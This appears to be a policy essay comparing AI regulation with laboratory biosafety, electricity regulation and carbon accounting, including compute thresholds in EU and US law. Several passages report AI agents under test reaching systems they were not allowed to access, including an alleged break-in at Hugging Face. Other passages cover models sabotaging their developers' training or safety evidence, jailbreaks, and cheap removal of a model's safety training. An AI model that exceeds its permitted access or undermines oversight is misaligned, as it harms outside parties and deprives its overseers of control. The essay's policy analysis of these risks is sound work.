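| Listed hazard | No | Partly, after testing | Partly, after testing | Partly, but users find new uses |
| Known place | Yes | Yes, unless someone makes a copy | Mostly | Only if the developer keeps the weights |
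| Few holders | Yes, at the frontier | Yes | A company's staff | No |
| Little pressure to release | Partly | Yes | No, since wider access makes the model more useful | No |
| Agreed measure of danger | No | No | No | No |

Frontier training takes place in large data centres belonging to a few companies, so inspectors would know where to go. But they wouldn't know everything a model could do, because developers discover many of its abilities during training or afterwards. Anthropic has compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a rocket boost. A list of known dangers is also of limited use against a system that can generate new ones. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes how a small drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidates within hours. Some were known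 poisons such as the nerve agent VX, but the software predicted that many others would be far more toxic.

Containment is also less dependable when the hazard can act. A virus may escape through a torn filter, but it doesn't search the building for one. An AI developer, unlike the designer of a level 4 laboratory, has to plan for a hazard that looks for weaknesses. In 2026, AI agents under test at more than one company reached outside systems that they should not have been able to access.

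**Storage of weights** is the closest match to laboratory security. Weights are valuable and kept under guard, and developers have commercial reasons to keep them there. Anthropic (2026) describes plans for level 3 that would mostly be familiar to a microbiologist. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, after stating a reason, using a hardware key and getting approval. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

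Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so a stocktake won't reveal the theft. Germs present the same problem to some extent, because a thief can grow more from a tiny sample, though he still has to carry it out and keep it alive. Laboratory rules are strict about insiders, but since May 2025 Anthropic's level 3 security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders and employees working for a foreign state from the threats it covers. Anthropic argued that mass misuse was more likely to come from a trick that defeats a model's safeguards for everyone than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. That may be right about biological misuse by amateurs, but it would be a weak reason to exclude insiders if a rival government badly wanted the model.

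AI companies use their own models internally to write code and run experiments, often long before customers can use them. Anthropic is concerned that a model used this way could sabotage the company's work by interfering with the training of later models or with the evidence about their safety. It recommends precautions such as dividing up access, reviewing code and monitoring what models do, and it plans to log all critical development work. These resemble laboratory procedures, but they sacrifice more usefulness. A virus in a sealed cabinet is still useful to the person studying it, whereas an AI system becomes more useful to a programmer as it gets access to more of the company's systems. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before using a new model in research is a modest form of quarantine, and it means giving up two weeks of the model's help.

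### Why containment mostly ends at public release

A vaccine company can profit from its work without giving customers access to the virus, whereas an AI developer sells the use of the model itself to as many people as possible. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that specialists handle nuclear materials, while ordinary people use AI. They see an argument for having people use advanced models remotely, on servers that the developer controls.

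This keeps the model in a known place, although its answers still go everywhere. The developer can also filter dangerous requests and ban abusive customers. These controls are valuable, but they are closer to a pharmacist's checks on who gets a drug than to a laboratory's airlock. They also have to work across a very large number of customers, some of whom look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get past the safeguards. Rules on particular uses, like those in the energy sector, may be a better guide.

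Publishing a model's weights removes even this control. People who download the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and releasing a safer version later does not change the copies they already have.

Containment at the leading companies may therefore only delay the spread of AI abilities. The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional gave an early example. In late 2023 the French company Mistral released an open model that matched GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, with about a quarter as many parameters. Smaller specialised models can be cheaper still. The newsletter estimated that training CodonBERT, which designs mRNA sequences, would cost about $1,000 on rented chips. A licensing system for a few frontier developers would miss models like CodonBERT, and might not keep a given ability scarce for long.

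The newsletter Hyperdimensional concluded that governments should control the physical steps towards a biological weapon rather than the models. Companies that make DNA to order could be required to screen what customers ask for, and laboratories that run experiments by remote control could be required to check who their customers are. The case for these controls is strong, because synthesis machines are specialised physical goods with relatively few suppliers, which is what containment needs. But Hyperdimensional also doubted that language models added much to the danger, citing a RAND study that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without them. That was in early 2024, and given Anthropic's account of its models in 2026, the result is no longer a good reason to ignore the models. Physical checks also don't prevent cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

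### Laboratories leak too

Defenders of containment for AI can reply that laboratories also fall well short of the ideal, yet few people want to abolish biosafety. In 1978, the year after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer, Janet Parker, died of the disease in Birmingham, England. She worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory, and experts have never agreed on how the virus reached her. In 2004, researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, and the mother of one of them died of it. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus reached English farms from a research site at Pirbright, probably through leaking drains.

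Registration is also incomplete. Since the select agent rules took effect in 2003, American officials have learned at least 100 times of listed agents at places not registered to hold them. A January 2024 proposal would make reporting such discoveries compulsory (Federal Register, 2024).

Containment is worth having for training, stored weights and internal use even if it occasionally fails, although the worst AI failure might be harder to bring under control than past laboratory outbreaks were. It helps much less with public release, where the developer deliberately gives others the product.

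Biologists also disagree about the list of germs their system depends on. The dispute concerns gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Supporters hope to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, while opponents fear the work could cause one. In July 2026 the US government announced a new policy, which Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International* (2026) describes as a shift from relying on lists of germs to judging risk. The policy covers any biological agent, bans federal funding for research it classes as dangerous, and sends uncertain cases to an independent review body. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

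Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the case-by-case review because no list could cover everything biologists might do. Others objected that the policy is vague. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight, thinks it could prove too lax or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes it is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Forty projects that officials stopped in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Federal agencies have until November 2026 to explain how they will apply the policy.

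Anthropic did much the same when it replaced fixed levels with arguments about risk, and it faces the same objection. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Biologists have a funder who can settle such disagreements by refusing to pay, but frontier developers raise most of their money privately. Even in biology, the government would need a new law from Congress to control privately funded work. The government's new policy also doesn't cover most purely computational research. Wain-Hobson explains that the ban applies to designing a dangerous germ on a computer only if the work results in an actual biological agent or involves a foreign institution or person that the government considers a concern.

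## How is the energy sector regulated, and could AI be regulated that way?

Containment suits hazards that their owners want to keep inside a facility. Electricity can kill people and burn down houses, but it is useful only once utilities deliver it to homes and factories. Governments therefore had to make it safe to use, which they did through many separate rules.

### From the coal mine to the toaster

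Take one kilowatt-hour of American electricity, roughly what a toaster would use in an hour, and suppose it came from coal. It passes through at least seven sets of rules:

1. The mine needs a permit, which obliges its owner to restore the land afterwards.
2. The power plant needs an air permit, which limits pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. (A nuclear plant or a large dam would need its own federal licence.)
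3. The plant sells its power wholesale under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).
4. The owners of high-voltage lines must follow national reliability standards. One of these requires them to keep trees away from the lines, because contact with branches has started several large blackouts.
5. A state commission oversees the local network and controls the price that the household pays.
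6. The wiring in the house has to follow an electrical code, which a local inspector checks.
7. A testing laboratory has usually certified the toaster, and a federal agency can seek a recall if it proves dangerous.

Each rule deals with a different harm and applies to someone who can prevent it. A toaster's maker, for example, can prevent some kitchen fires but not a blackout. As FERC explains, federal reliability standards cover the high-voltage network because a problem there can black out an area hundreds of miles away. States regulate local lines, which a falling branch or a skidding car might bring down.

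### Safety rules came after the wires

Almost none of today's energy regulation existed when Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in September 1882. Companies strung wires over the streets however they liked. In October 1889 the current killed a lineman, John Feeks, above a crowded Manhattan street. That winter the city shut off so many lines that much of New York went back to gas lamps and candles. Edison, whose system used direct current, took the opportunity to call for a ban on alternating current, which his rivals sold. Both kinds of current are dangerous at high voltage, so the ban would have helped his company more than the public.

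Insurers acted on electrical safety earlier than most governments because they paid for the fires. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters published rules for wiring, and owners who followed them got cheaper insurance. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* traces Underwriters Laboratories to the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where a young engineer, William Henry Merrill, inspected many new and unproven installations. He founded the laboratory a year later to test electrical equipment. A national wiring code followed in 1897, after its drafters sent it to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. An insurers' association sponsored the code until 1911, and many states and cities wrote it into law.

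This worked because electrical fires were common, fairly easy to trace and small enough to insure. Underwriters could tell from a few years of claims which kinds of wiring caused fires. Everyday AI mistakes in billing or customer service may eventually meet these conditions, but AI catastrophes don't, because there are no past claims to learn from and a single event could cost more than any insurer can pay.

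Price control came later and had a different purpose, which was to stop monopolies from overcharging. Two companies that ran wires down the same street would pay for the network twice, so one firm could usually serve a town more cheaply than two. Economists call this a natural monopoly. In 1898 Samuel Insull, head of Chicago Edison, proposed that the authorities control the company's rates and grant it an exclusive franchise in return, as Giberson describes in *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities*. According to the Wisconsin Court System's *Articles on Wisconsin legal history*, the state's 1907 utility law limited companies to "reasonable" rates. More than 20 other states soon had commissions of their own. Troesken, an economic historian, distinguishes three explanations for these commissions, of which the traditional one is that they served the public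 interest where competition could not. Insull's support suggests that companies expected to benefit as well.

Britain passed a national law much sooner. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let the Board of Trade, a government department, authorise companies to supply a district. It also let the local authority buy them out after 21 years for the second-hand value of their equipment. In February 1888 a minister told Parliament that the Board had granted 64 orders and licences to companies and 17 to local authorities, and knew of none in use, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament. The engineering institution IET says that the buyout clause discouraged enterprise. Later that year Parliament extended the period to 42 years, and a wave of new companies followed.

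The clause was probably only partly to blame. In 1882 investors put £2.2 million into 39 electrical ventures in London. The best known, Anglo-American Brush, paid a special dividend from the cash it had collected from its licensees, then revealed that it had bank loans to repay. Its shares collapsed, and investors avoided the industry for years. Determined companies could also get round the Act, as one in Liverpool did by running its cables over roofs instead of under streets. The British case is therefore a reason to be careful with long-term rules for a technology that nobody understands yet, but it is weak evidence that early regulation stopped electrification.

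Later, public action sped up the development of Britain's electricity supply. American power was cheaper because large stations served wide areas. This required a grid, which Britain's separate companies had little reason to build. Parliament created a Central Electricity Board in 1926 to build the grid, and within about nine years Britain had caught up with the best American practice.

### How grid standards became compulsory

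The reliability rules for America's high-voltage network were voluntary until this century. First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, trace how they became mandatory. Both are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), so they are not neutral about its record, but the main events are well documented. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, utilities formed the council that is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote criteria for running the grid and relied on peer pressure to enforce them. Utilities had good reason to cooperate, since one company's failure could black out its neighbours.

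The shared danger did not make everyone comply. In the 1990s, as the industry became more competitive, a panel of the council and a government task force concluded that the rules had to be mandatory. The council drafted a law to make its standards binding. Several bills in Congress included the draft, but none passed.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit more than 50 million people in eight U.S. states and parts of Canada and cost about $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded in *August 14th Blackout* (2004) that it could have been prevented. According to CBS News, the task force found that an Ohio power company and others whose failures led to the blackout had largely ignored many of the voluntary rules. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties.

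Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which used the council's draft almost word for word. Under the new section 215 of the Federal Power Act, FERC certifies one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards, and in 2006 it chose NERC. Each standard becomes binding in the United States when FERC approves it. The law covers every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage network, not only the private utilities whose rates FERC already regulated.

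The industry still largely writes its own standards. Engineers draft a standard in open meetings, and ten groups, including generators, transmission operators and large customers, then vote on it. If a supermajority approves, the draft goes to NERC's board and then to FERC, which can reject it. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a subject the industry has neglected. More than 80 standards are now in force.

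The 2005 Act set the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $1,584,648 by 2025. A 30-day violation could cost up to $47.5 million. Penalties are usually much smaller, because FERC and NERC must match them to the seriousness of the violation and consider what the company did to fix it. The maximum for nuclear plants is only $372,240 per violation per day, according to the Federal Register (2026), but the nuclear regulator can also suspend a plant's operating licence.

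NERC keeps a register of who must comply. It generally covers lines of 100 kilovolts or more and generating units above a set size, but NERC can add any smaller company that is material to the network's reliability. The register usually held 1,200 to 1,400 names, until NERC pushed to add the owners of wind and solar plants and the total passed 1,800.

Blackouts have continued under mandatory standards. FERC has investigated a 2011 outage in Arizona and southern California and several cold-weather failures. But investigators can now punish the kind of neglect that preceded the 2003 blackout.

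### Could AI developers write their own standards?

In 2024 the policy institute CEPA published a proposal by Christopher Covino to copy this arrangement for AI. An industry body would write and enforce binding standards, and a technically competent government agency would oversee it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, could grow into that body. Covino thought Congress would accept this more readily than a conventional regulator. He also expected objections about lax standards and regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the body meant to restrain them.

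Under the grid model, the people who understand a system write its rules, and the government can reject them. This requires some agreement about good practice. NERC and its predecessor had almost four decades of experience with voluntary criteria when the first standards became binding in 2007. AI developers have had safety policies for only a few years, and they don't agree on how to measure danger. An AI standards body could start with better-understood matters, such as the security of model weights and the reporting of incidents, and wait to set limits on capabilities until the science improves.

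This regulatory model also needs voters who are harmed when the rules are too weak. Grid customers have a vote, and a careless utility can cause blackouts for neighbouring utilities. If a handful of frontier AI developers voted on their own obligations, they would face much less restraint. A law could also give votes to hospitals, banks and security researchers, but the developers would still know far more about their AI systems than the other voters.

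The history of the power grid in the 1990s is a reason not to rely on voluntary commitments in the meantime. Power companies shared an interest in safety and had a respected industry body, but experts on the grid still thought competition would undermine the voluntary rules. Competition among AI developers is at least as intense. The experts' agreement wasn't enough to produce a law, though, and Congress passed one only after a blackout that cost $10 billion.

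### Is AI more like electricity or nuclear power?

The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) opposes a single agency for AI, citing the history of electricity and nuclear power. It argues that if a government in 1900 had created a Department of Electricity to write one code for everything with a wire or a battery, the department would have failed because the job was too complex. Governments instead put electrical rules into building codes and product safety law. In 1946, however, the United States put a single Atomic Energy Commission in charge of all civilian and military uses of nuclear energy. The article reports that many energy analysts blame this centralisation, which continued under the commission's successor, for the slow licensing of new plants. It does not oppose regulation in general, and it criticises Congress for giving tax privileges to early internet businesses.

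AI Frontiers reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Countries can restrict nuclear technology because it needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have evaded controls on them, and better algorithms mean developers need fewer. AI also becomes more valuable gradually, whereas even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. AI Frontiers would rather adapt the institutions that already oversee areas such as medicine, aviation and telecommunications.

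The nuclear half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because reactor orders boomed under a single agency. American utilities ordered 131 reactors between 1971 and 1974, while the Atomic Energy Commission was still in charge. Orders then collapsed as demand for electricity slowed, interest rates rose and the cost of building a plant went from about $150 per kilowatt in 1971 to more than $600 after 1976. Licensing may have added to the costs. Utilities cancelled 63 reactors between 1975 and 1980, and orders stopped in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

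The electricity side of the comparison leaves out most of the supply chain. A toaster company can concentrate on toasters because other regulators oversee power plants and the grid. Nuclear plants have their own regulator because an accident could be severe however customers use the power, but the electricity they produce runs through the same wires, under the same codes, as any other. A government can therefore have a specialist agency for one dangerous step and ordinary rules for the rest.

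Whether AI needs such an agency depends on how much of its danger comes from the model rather than from how people use it. Unlike electricity, an AI model may have hidden abilities that the businesses building on it discover too late, and a hospital that rents access to the model can't retrain it. Covino compares rules that cover only such customers to regulating drivers but not carmakers. He gives the example of Delta, an airline that faced investigations and lawsuits over flights cancelled after a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike. He expected CrowdStrike to escape legal consequences.

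Some AI harms also occur before there is any customer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test, so no rule about hospitals, banks or toys would have applied. In most of its uses, AI resembles electricity, and sector regulators should oversee it. Training and testing frontier models is more like running a nuclear plant, because an accident can hurt outsiders whatever the model is for. A specialist regulator makes sense for training and testing, but it would have a harder job than a nuclear regulator because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

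### Which steps does AI law cover?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to both models and uses. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the European market have had to document them, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-weight models have exemptions. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can put a model below that threshold in the same category if the model is capable enough, much as NERC can register a small but important company.

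The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Companies that supply AI for these purposes will have to manage the risks, keep logs and enable people to oversee the system. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts, to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline.

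The United States has no comparable federal statute. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and, unlike grid penalties, does not increase with each day the violation continues. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers large developers.

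Other states have taken different approaches. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 over the industry's objections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 act with one based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that this removed important testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed duties like California's, along with plans to protect children who use chatbots. His bill died in the state senate after the Trump administration opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

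| Electricity | Nearest step in AI | Main AI rules in the EU and United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining fuel | Obtaining chips and data | US export controls on advanced chips, and EU copyright duties |
| Running a power plant | Training and testing a frontier model | Risk assessment and disclosure, but no licence |
| Keeping the grid reliable | Keeping models secure and under control | EU duties for the largest models, and incident reports in California |
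| Controlling prices | Charging for access | None specific to AI |
| Wiring a building | Installing AI in a hospital or bank | Existing sector laws, with EU high-risk duties to come |
| Selling an appliance | Selling a product that contains AI | Consumer law, with further EU duties to come |

The largest gap is at the second step. A company doesn't need a licence from the EU or any American government to train a frontier model, and no official has to approve the model before release. Internal use is also lightly regulated. The EU duties mostly begin when a provider puts a model on the market, and California asks for information about internal risks but doesn't limit them. Neither place has an equivalent of the toaster recall that works once a model's weights are published.

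Congress may still change the American arrangement. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November, one of its sponsors released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what the party would do about AI.

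Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and have states deal with fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. This is close to the arrangement for electricity, and it seems sensible for the uses of AI. It is less clear what states should do about training until Congress acts. A utility can run its lines differently in each state, but a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state's rules on training may in effect apply nationwide. The industry sees this as a reason for a single national standard, but it also means that one state's law can do some good in the meantime.

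### When everyone complies and the harm still grows

Even a complete set of rules can miss a harm that comes from the sector as a whole. Early American limits on sulphur dioxide were mainly concerned with the concentration in the air around a plant. A utility could meet them by building a taller chimney, which spread the same amount of gas over a wider area. Every plant could comply while total emissions rose. American electricity generation grew by almost 7.5% a year in the 1960s, enough to double in a decade, so even a rule that halved the sulphur from each kilowatt-hour would have done no more than hold the total steady. Congress restricted the use of tall chimneys in the 1970s, but a limit on each plant still put no ceiling on the number of plants. (A cap on total emissions from power plants came in 1990.)

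Hiring software could cause a similar problem. Suppose ten employers each use a different system, and each system has an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular qualified applicant. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same system, and it gives them the same answer, the chance is 20%. Each employer can keep its logs, have a manager review the decisions and show that its error rate is no worse than before. But the harm comes from how many employers have bought the same product, and no single employer controls that. The European duty to assess systemic risks might cover some of this harm, but it falls on the provider of each model, who sees only part of the labour market.

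Besides writing standards, NERC assesses the reliability of the entire electricity network for each season and for the years ahead, and can warn of a shortage that no single company would notice. A public body could do the same for AI by tracking how many employers, banks or hospitals depend on one model. This would be much easier to set up than a licensing system, but a warning wouldn't by itself limit that number.

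### What a grid has that AI lacks

The main obstacle to regulating AI like electricity is that local monopolies sell electricity as a uniform product over a physical network, and AI services have none of these features.

Regulators can find an electricity network because it is physical. Transmission lines don't move, people nearby notice when one fails, and an operator can disconnect a customer who endangers others. But someone who loses access to one AI service can switch to another within minutes, or run an open-weight model at home.

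Utilities were unusually easy to regulate because each had a local monopoly. Under Insull's bargain, a company that had to trim more trees could ask its state commission to let it recover the cost from customers, who had nowhere else to go. The company couldn't move its network to a more lenient state either. An AI developer has no captive customers, so if it takes a costly precaution, it can lose business to a rival that doesn't. High training costs could eventually leave only a few developers, and price control might then become relevant, but customers around the world would still be able to choose among them.

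Electricity's uniformity matters most for writing standards. A kilowatt-hour is the same whether it comes from coal or sunlight, so an engineer can specify the voltage at a socket and test whether the supply meets it. Two answers from an AI model may use the same amount of computing even though one corrects a student's essay and the other finds a way into a hospital's network. A regulator can meter the computing but can't use that measurement to distinguish between the two answers.

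## Is there a unit for AI like the tonne of carbon?

Most carbon policy only needs to measure how much carbon dioxide people emit, because the harm from a tonne doesn't depend on where they burn the fuel or what they use it for. The gas spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, and much of it stays there for centuries. A government can therefore add up tonnes without judging which journey or kilowatt-hour was more worthwhile.

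Carbon emissions from fuel are also easy to calculate without measuring them where the fuel is burned. Nearly all the carbon in a fuel ends up as carbon dioxide, and each tonne of carbon combines with oxygen to make about 3.7 tonnes of the gas. Regulators can therefore roughly estimate emissions from the amount of coal, oil and gas entering the economy. This makes upstream regulation possible, which means applying a rule where a resource enters the economy, such as a mine or a port, instead of putting a meter on every car and boiler. In 2009 Gilbert Metcalf and David Weisbach estimated that the United States could tax about 80% of its emissions by collecting from fewer than 3,000 taxpayers.

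The tonne is harder to apply outside fuel. Methane from wells, rice paddies and cattle traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down in about a decade. A tonne of it counts as nearly 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century and more than 80 over 20 years, and choosing between those periods is partly a judgment about how much near-term warming matters. Land is harder still, because the carbon in a forest doesn't pass through ports where it can be measured, as fuel does, and estimates of what clearing it releases have wide margins. Offsets cause the most argument. A landowner sells a credit for trees left standing, but the credit offsets emissions only to the extent that it prevented felling, which no instrument can measure. Carbon accounting works best for fuel, so whether AI can have a similar unit depends on whether anything in AI can be counted the way fuel is.

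### The case for counting compute

The usual candidate is compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, the other things a developer needs, because it has four properties.

Compute is detectable in large quantities. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that was state of the art in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling and needs a large building with planning permission. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and a chip busy with one job can't do another, whereas a published algorithm can serve everyone at once. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet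 machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

The supply chain for compute is more concentrated than those for carbon and uranium, so a chip factory looks like an even better place for upstream regulation than a coal mine. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each type of equipment under international nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

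However, a chip goes on calculating for years, while each tonne of coal sold burns once and releases a known amount of carbon dioxide. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and manages 40% of that in practice, then 10²⁶ operations would take about 8,000 chips running for a year, or 32,000 running for three months. Like a count of furnaces, a register of chip sales would show which companies could do this, but not which of them had.

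A regulator has to check downstream, at the data centre, to learn what the chips are doing. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing, which helps answer the objection that monitoring would expose trade secrets and private data.

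### How developers count, and what the count triggers

A developer can estimate training compute in two ways. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the training time. With the figures above, 20,000 chips running for 100 days perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. The architecture method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), so training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

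According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the European Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. That margin may be optimistic, because *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, cites work in which the two methods differ by up to a factor of two. When the gap is that large, at least one estimate must fall outside the 30% margin. The study recommends that developers report both estimates, so that a large gap prompts questions. An error of this size matters little for a model far above a limit, but it could decide whether a model close to the limit counts as above or below it.

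Compute does have an advantage over most measures of AI, such as tests of what a model can do, because a developer knows the figure before the model exists. This is the main reason lawmakers chose compute as a trigger.

| Law | Training compute above | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under Commission guidelines | 10²³ operations, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Usually counts as a general-purpose model, with duties on documentation, copyright and a summary of training data |
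| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Presumption of systemic risk, with notice to the Commission, testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report for each new model, and incident reports; above $500 million in revenue, also a safety framework and risk summaries |
| Illinois, Senate Bill 315, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Duties modelled on California's, with yearly independent audits for large developers |

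The lowest limit, 10²³ operations, is a rule of thumb. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this amount is typical for a model with a billion parameters, and that a model above the limit can still fall outside the category if it is too narrow. The next limit, 10²⁵ operations, creates a presumption that a developer can contest. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this limit, but may argue in the same notice that the model is less capable than presumed.

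The American limits are higher and cover fewer models. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, counts only a handful of models above 10²⁶ operations in 2026, and reports projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Audits are the main new requirement in Illinois. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

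None of these laws limits how much compute a developer may use. They use the amount of compute to decide which developers have to answer questions. A carbon tax uses the tonne to decide how much a polluter pays, which requires a much better unit.

### An operation has no fixed harm

The harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, h in the earlier example of 100 countries, is uncertain but roughly the same for every tonne. Compute has no similarly constant harm per operation, whether it is used to train a model or to run one. For example, the same 10²⁴ operations of training can produce a model that forecasts storms or one that writes cyberattacks.

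Models trained with less compute are not reliably safer either. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human expert, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. It shows how capable a specialised model can be with little compute, though it is not a weapon. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, tried to allow for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences and 10²⁶ for the rest. Climate negotiators similarly count a tonne of methane as many tonnes of carbon dioxide. But they can derive the conversion rate from physics once they have chosen a time period, whereas the thousandfold difference between the order's thresholds was an informed guess about biology.

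The changes to a model that take the least computation may be the most dangerous. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 chat model with one chip, $200 and a negligible number of operations.

Compute loosely tracks general capability. For over a decade, more training compute has been associated with better performance across language models, and the largest runs have tended to produce new abilities. Erben and colleagues therefore want to use compute to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and to have people who test those models judge how dangerous they are. Limiting compute to this use seems right to me, and it is a much more modest use than the tonne of carbon has.

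### A fixed limit drifts

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2036 will warm the planet about as much as one emitted today, but a computing operation achieves more each year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If efficiency triples each year, then in three years 10²⁶ operations will train a model as good as one that needs 2.7 × 10²⁷ today, which is 27 times as many. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, they will match 2.2 × 10²⁸ of today's operations, or 216 times as many.

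The same arithmetic lets capable models slip under a limit. At the slower rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below the European limit as well as the American ones. It would also be cheap. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁵ operations at around $7 million and say that the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. On those figures, today's $70 million training run would cost about $1 million in three years, or about $130,000 if efficiency grows sixfold. (This leaves out salaries and failed experiments.)

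Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That means efficiency grows about 2.8 times a year, within a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Their data ended in 2023, and later estimates go up to about six times a year. They measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for the skills that worry regulators may fall at a different pace.

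Whether lawmakers should lower or raise the limit in response depends on its purpose. They would have to keep lowering it to cover every model as capable as today's 10²⁶ models. It would reach 10²³ operations in a little over six years at the slower rate and in under four at the faster one, and would then cover a great many ordinary companies. If the limit is meant to cover only the leading models, lawmakers would have to raise it, because those models keep using more computation. Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its limit to 10²⁶ operations and review the figure twice a year, or to tie it to the largest known training run.

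A rising limit is useful against the danger that a new model can do something no earlier model could. It does not address the spread of abilities that were alarming three years before, so a government worried about those needs other tools, such as the checks on DNA orders discussed earlier. Drift would cause even more trouble for a policy that rationed compute, because a tradable permit for 10²⁶ operations would allow a more capable model each year, and a fixed global cap would loosen in the same way.

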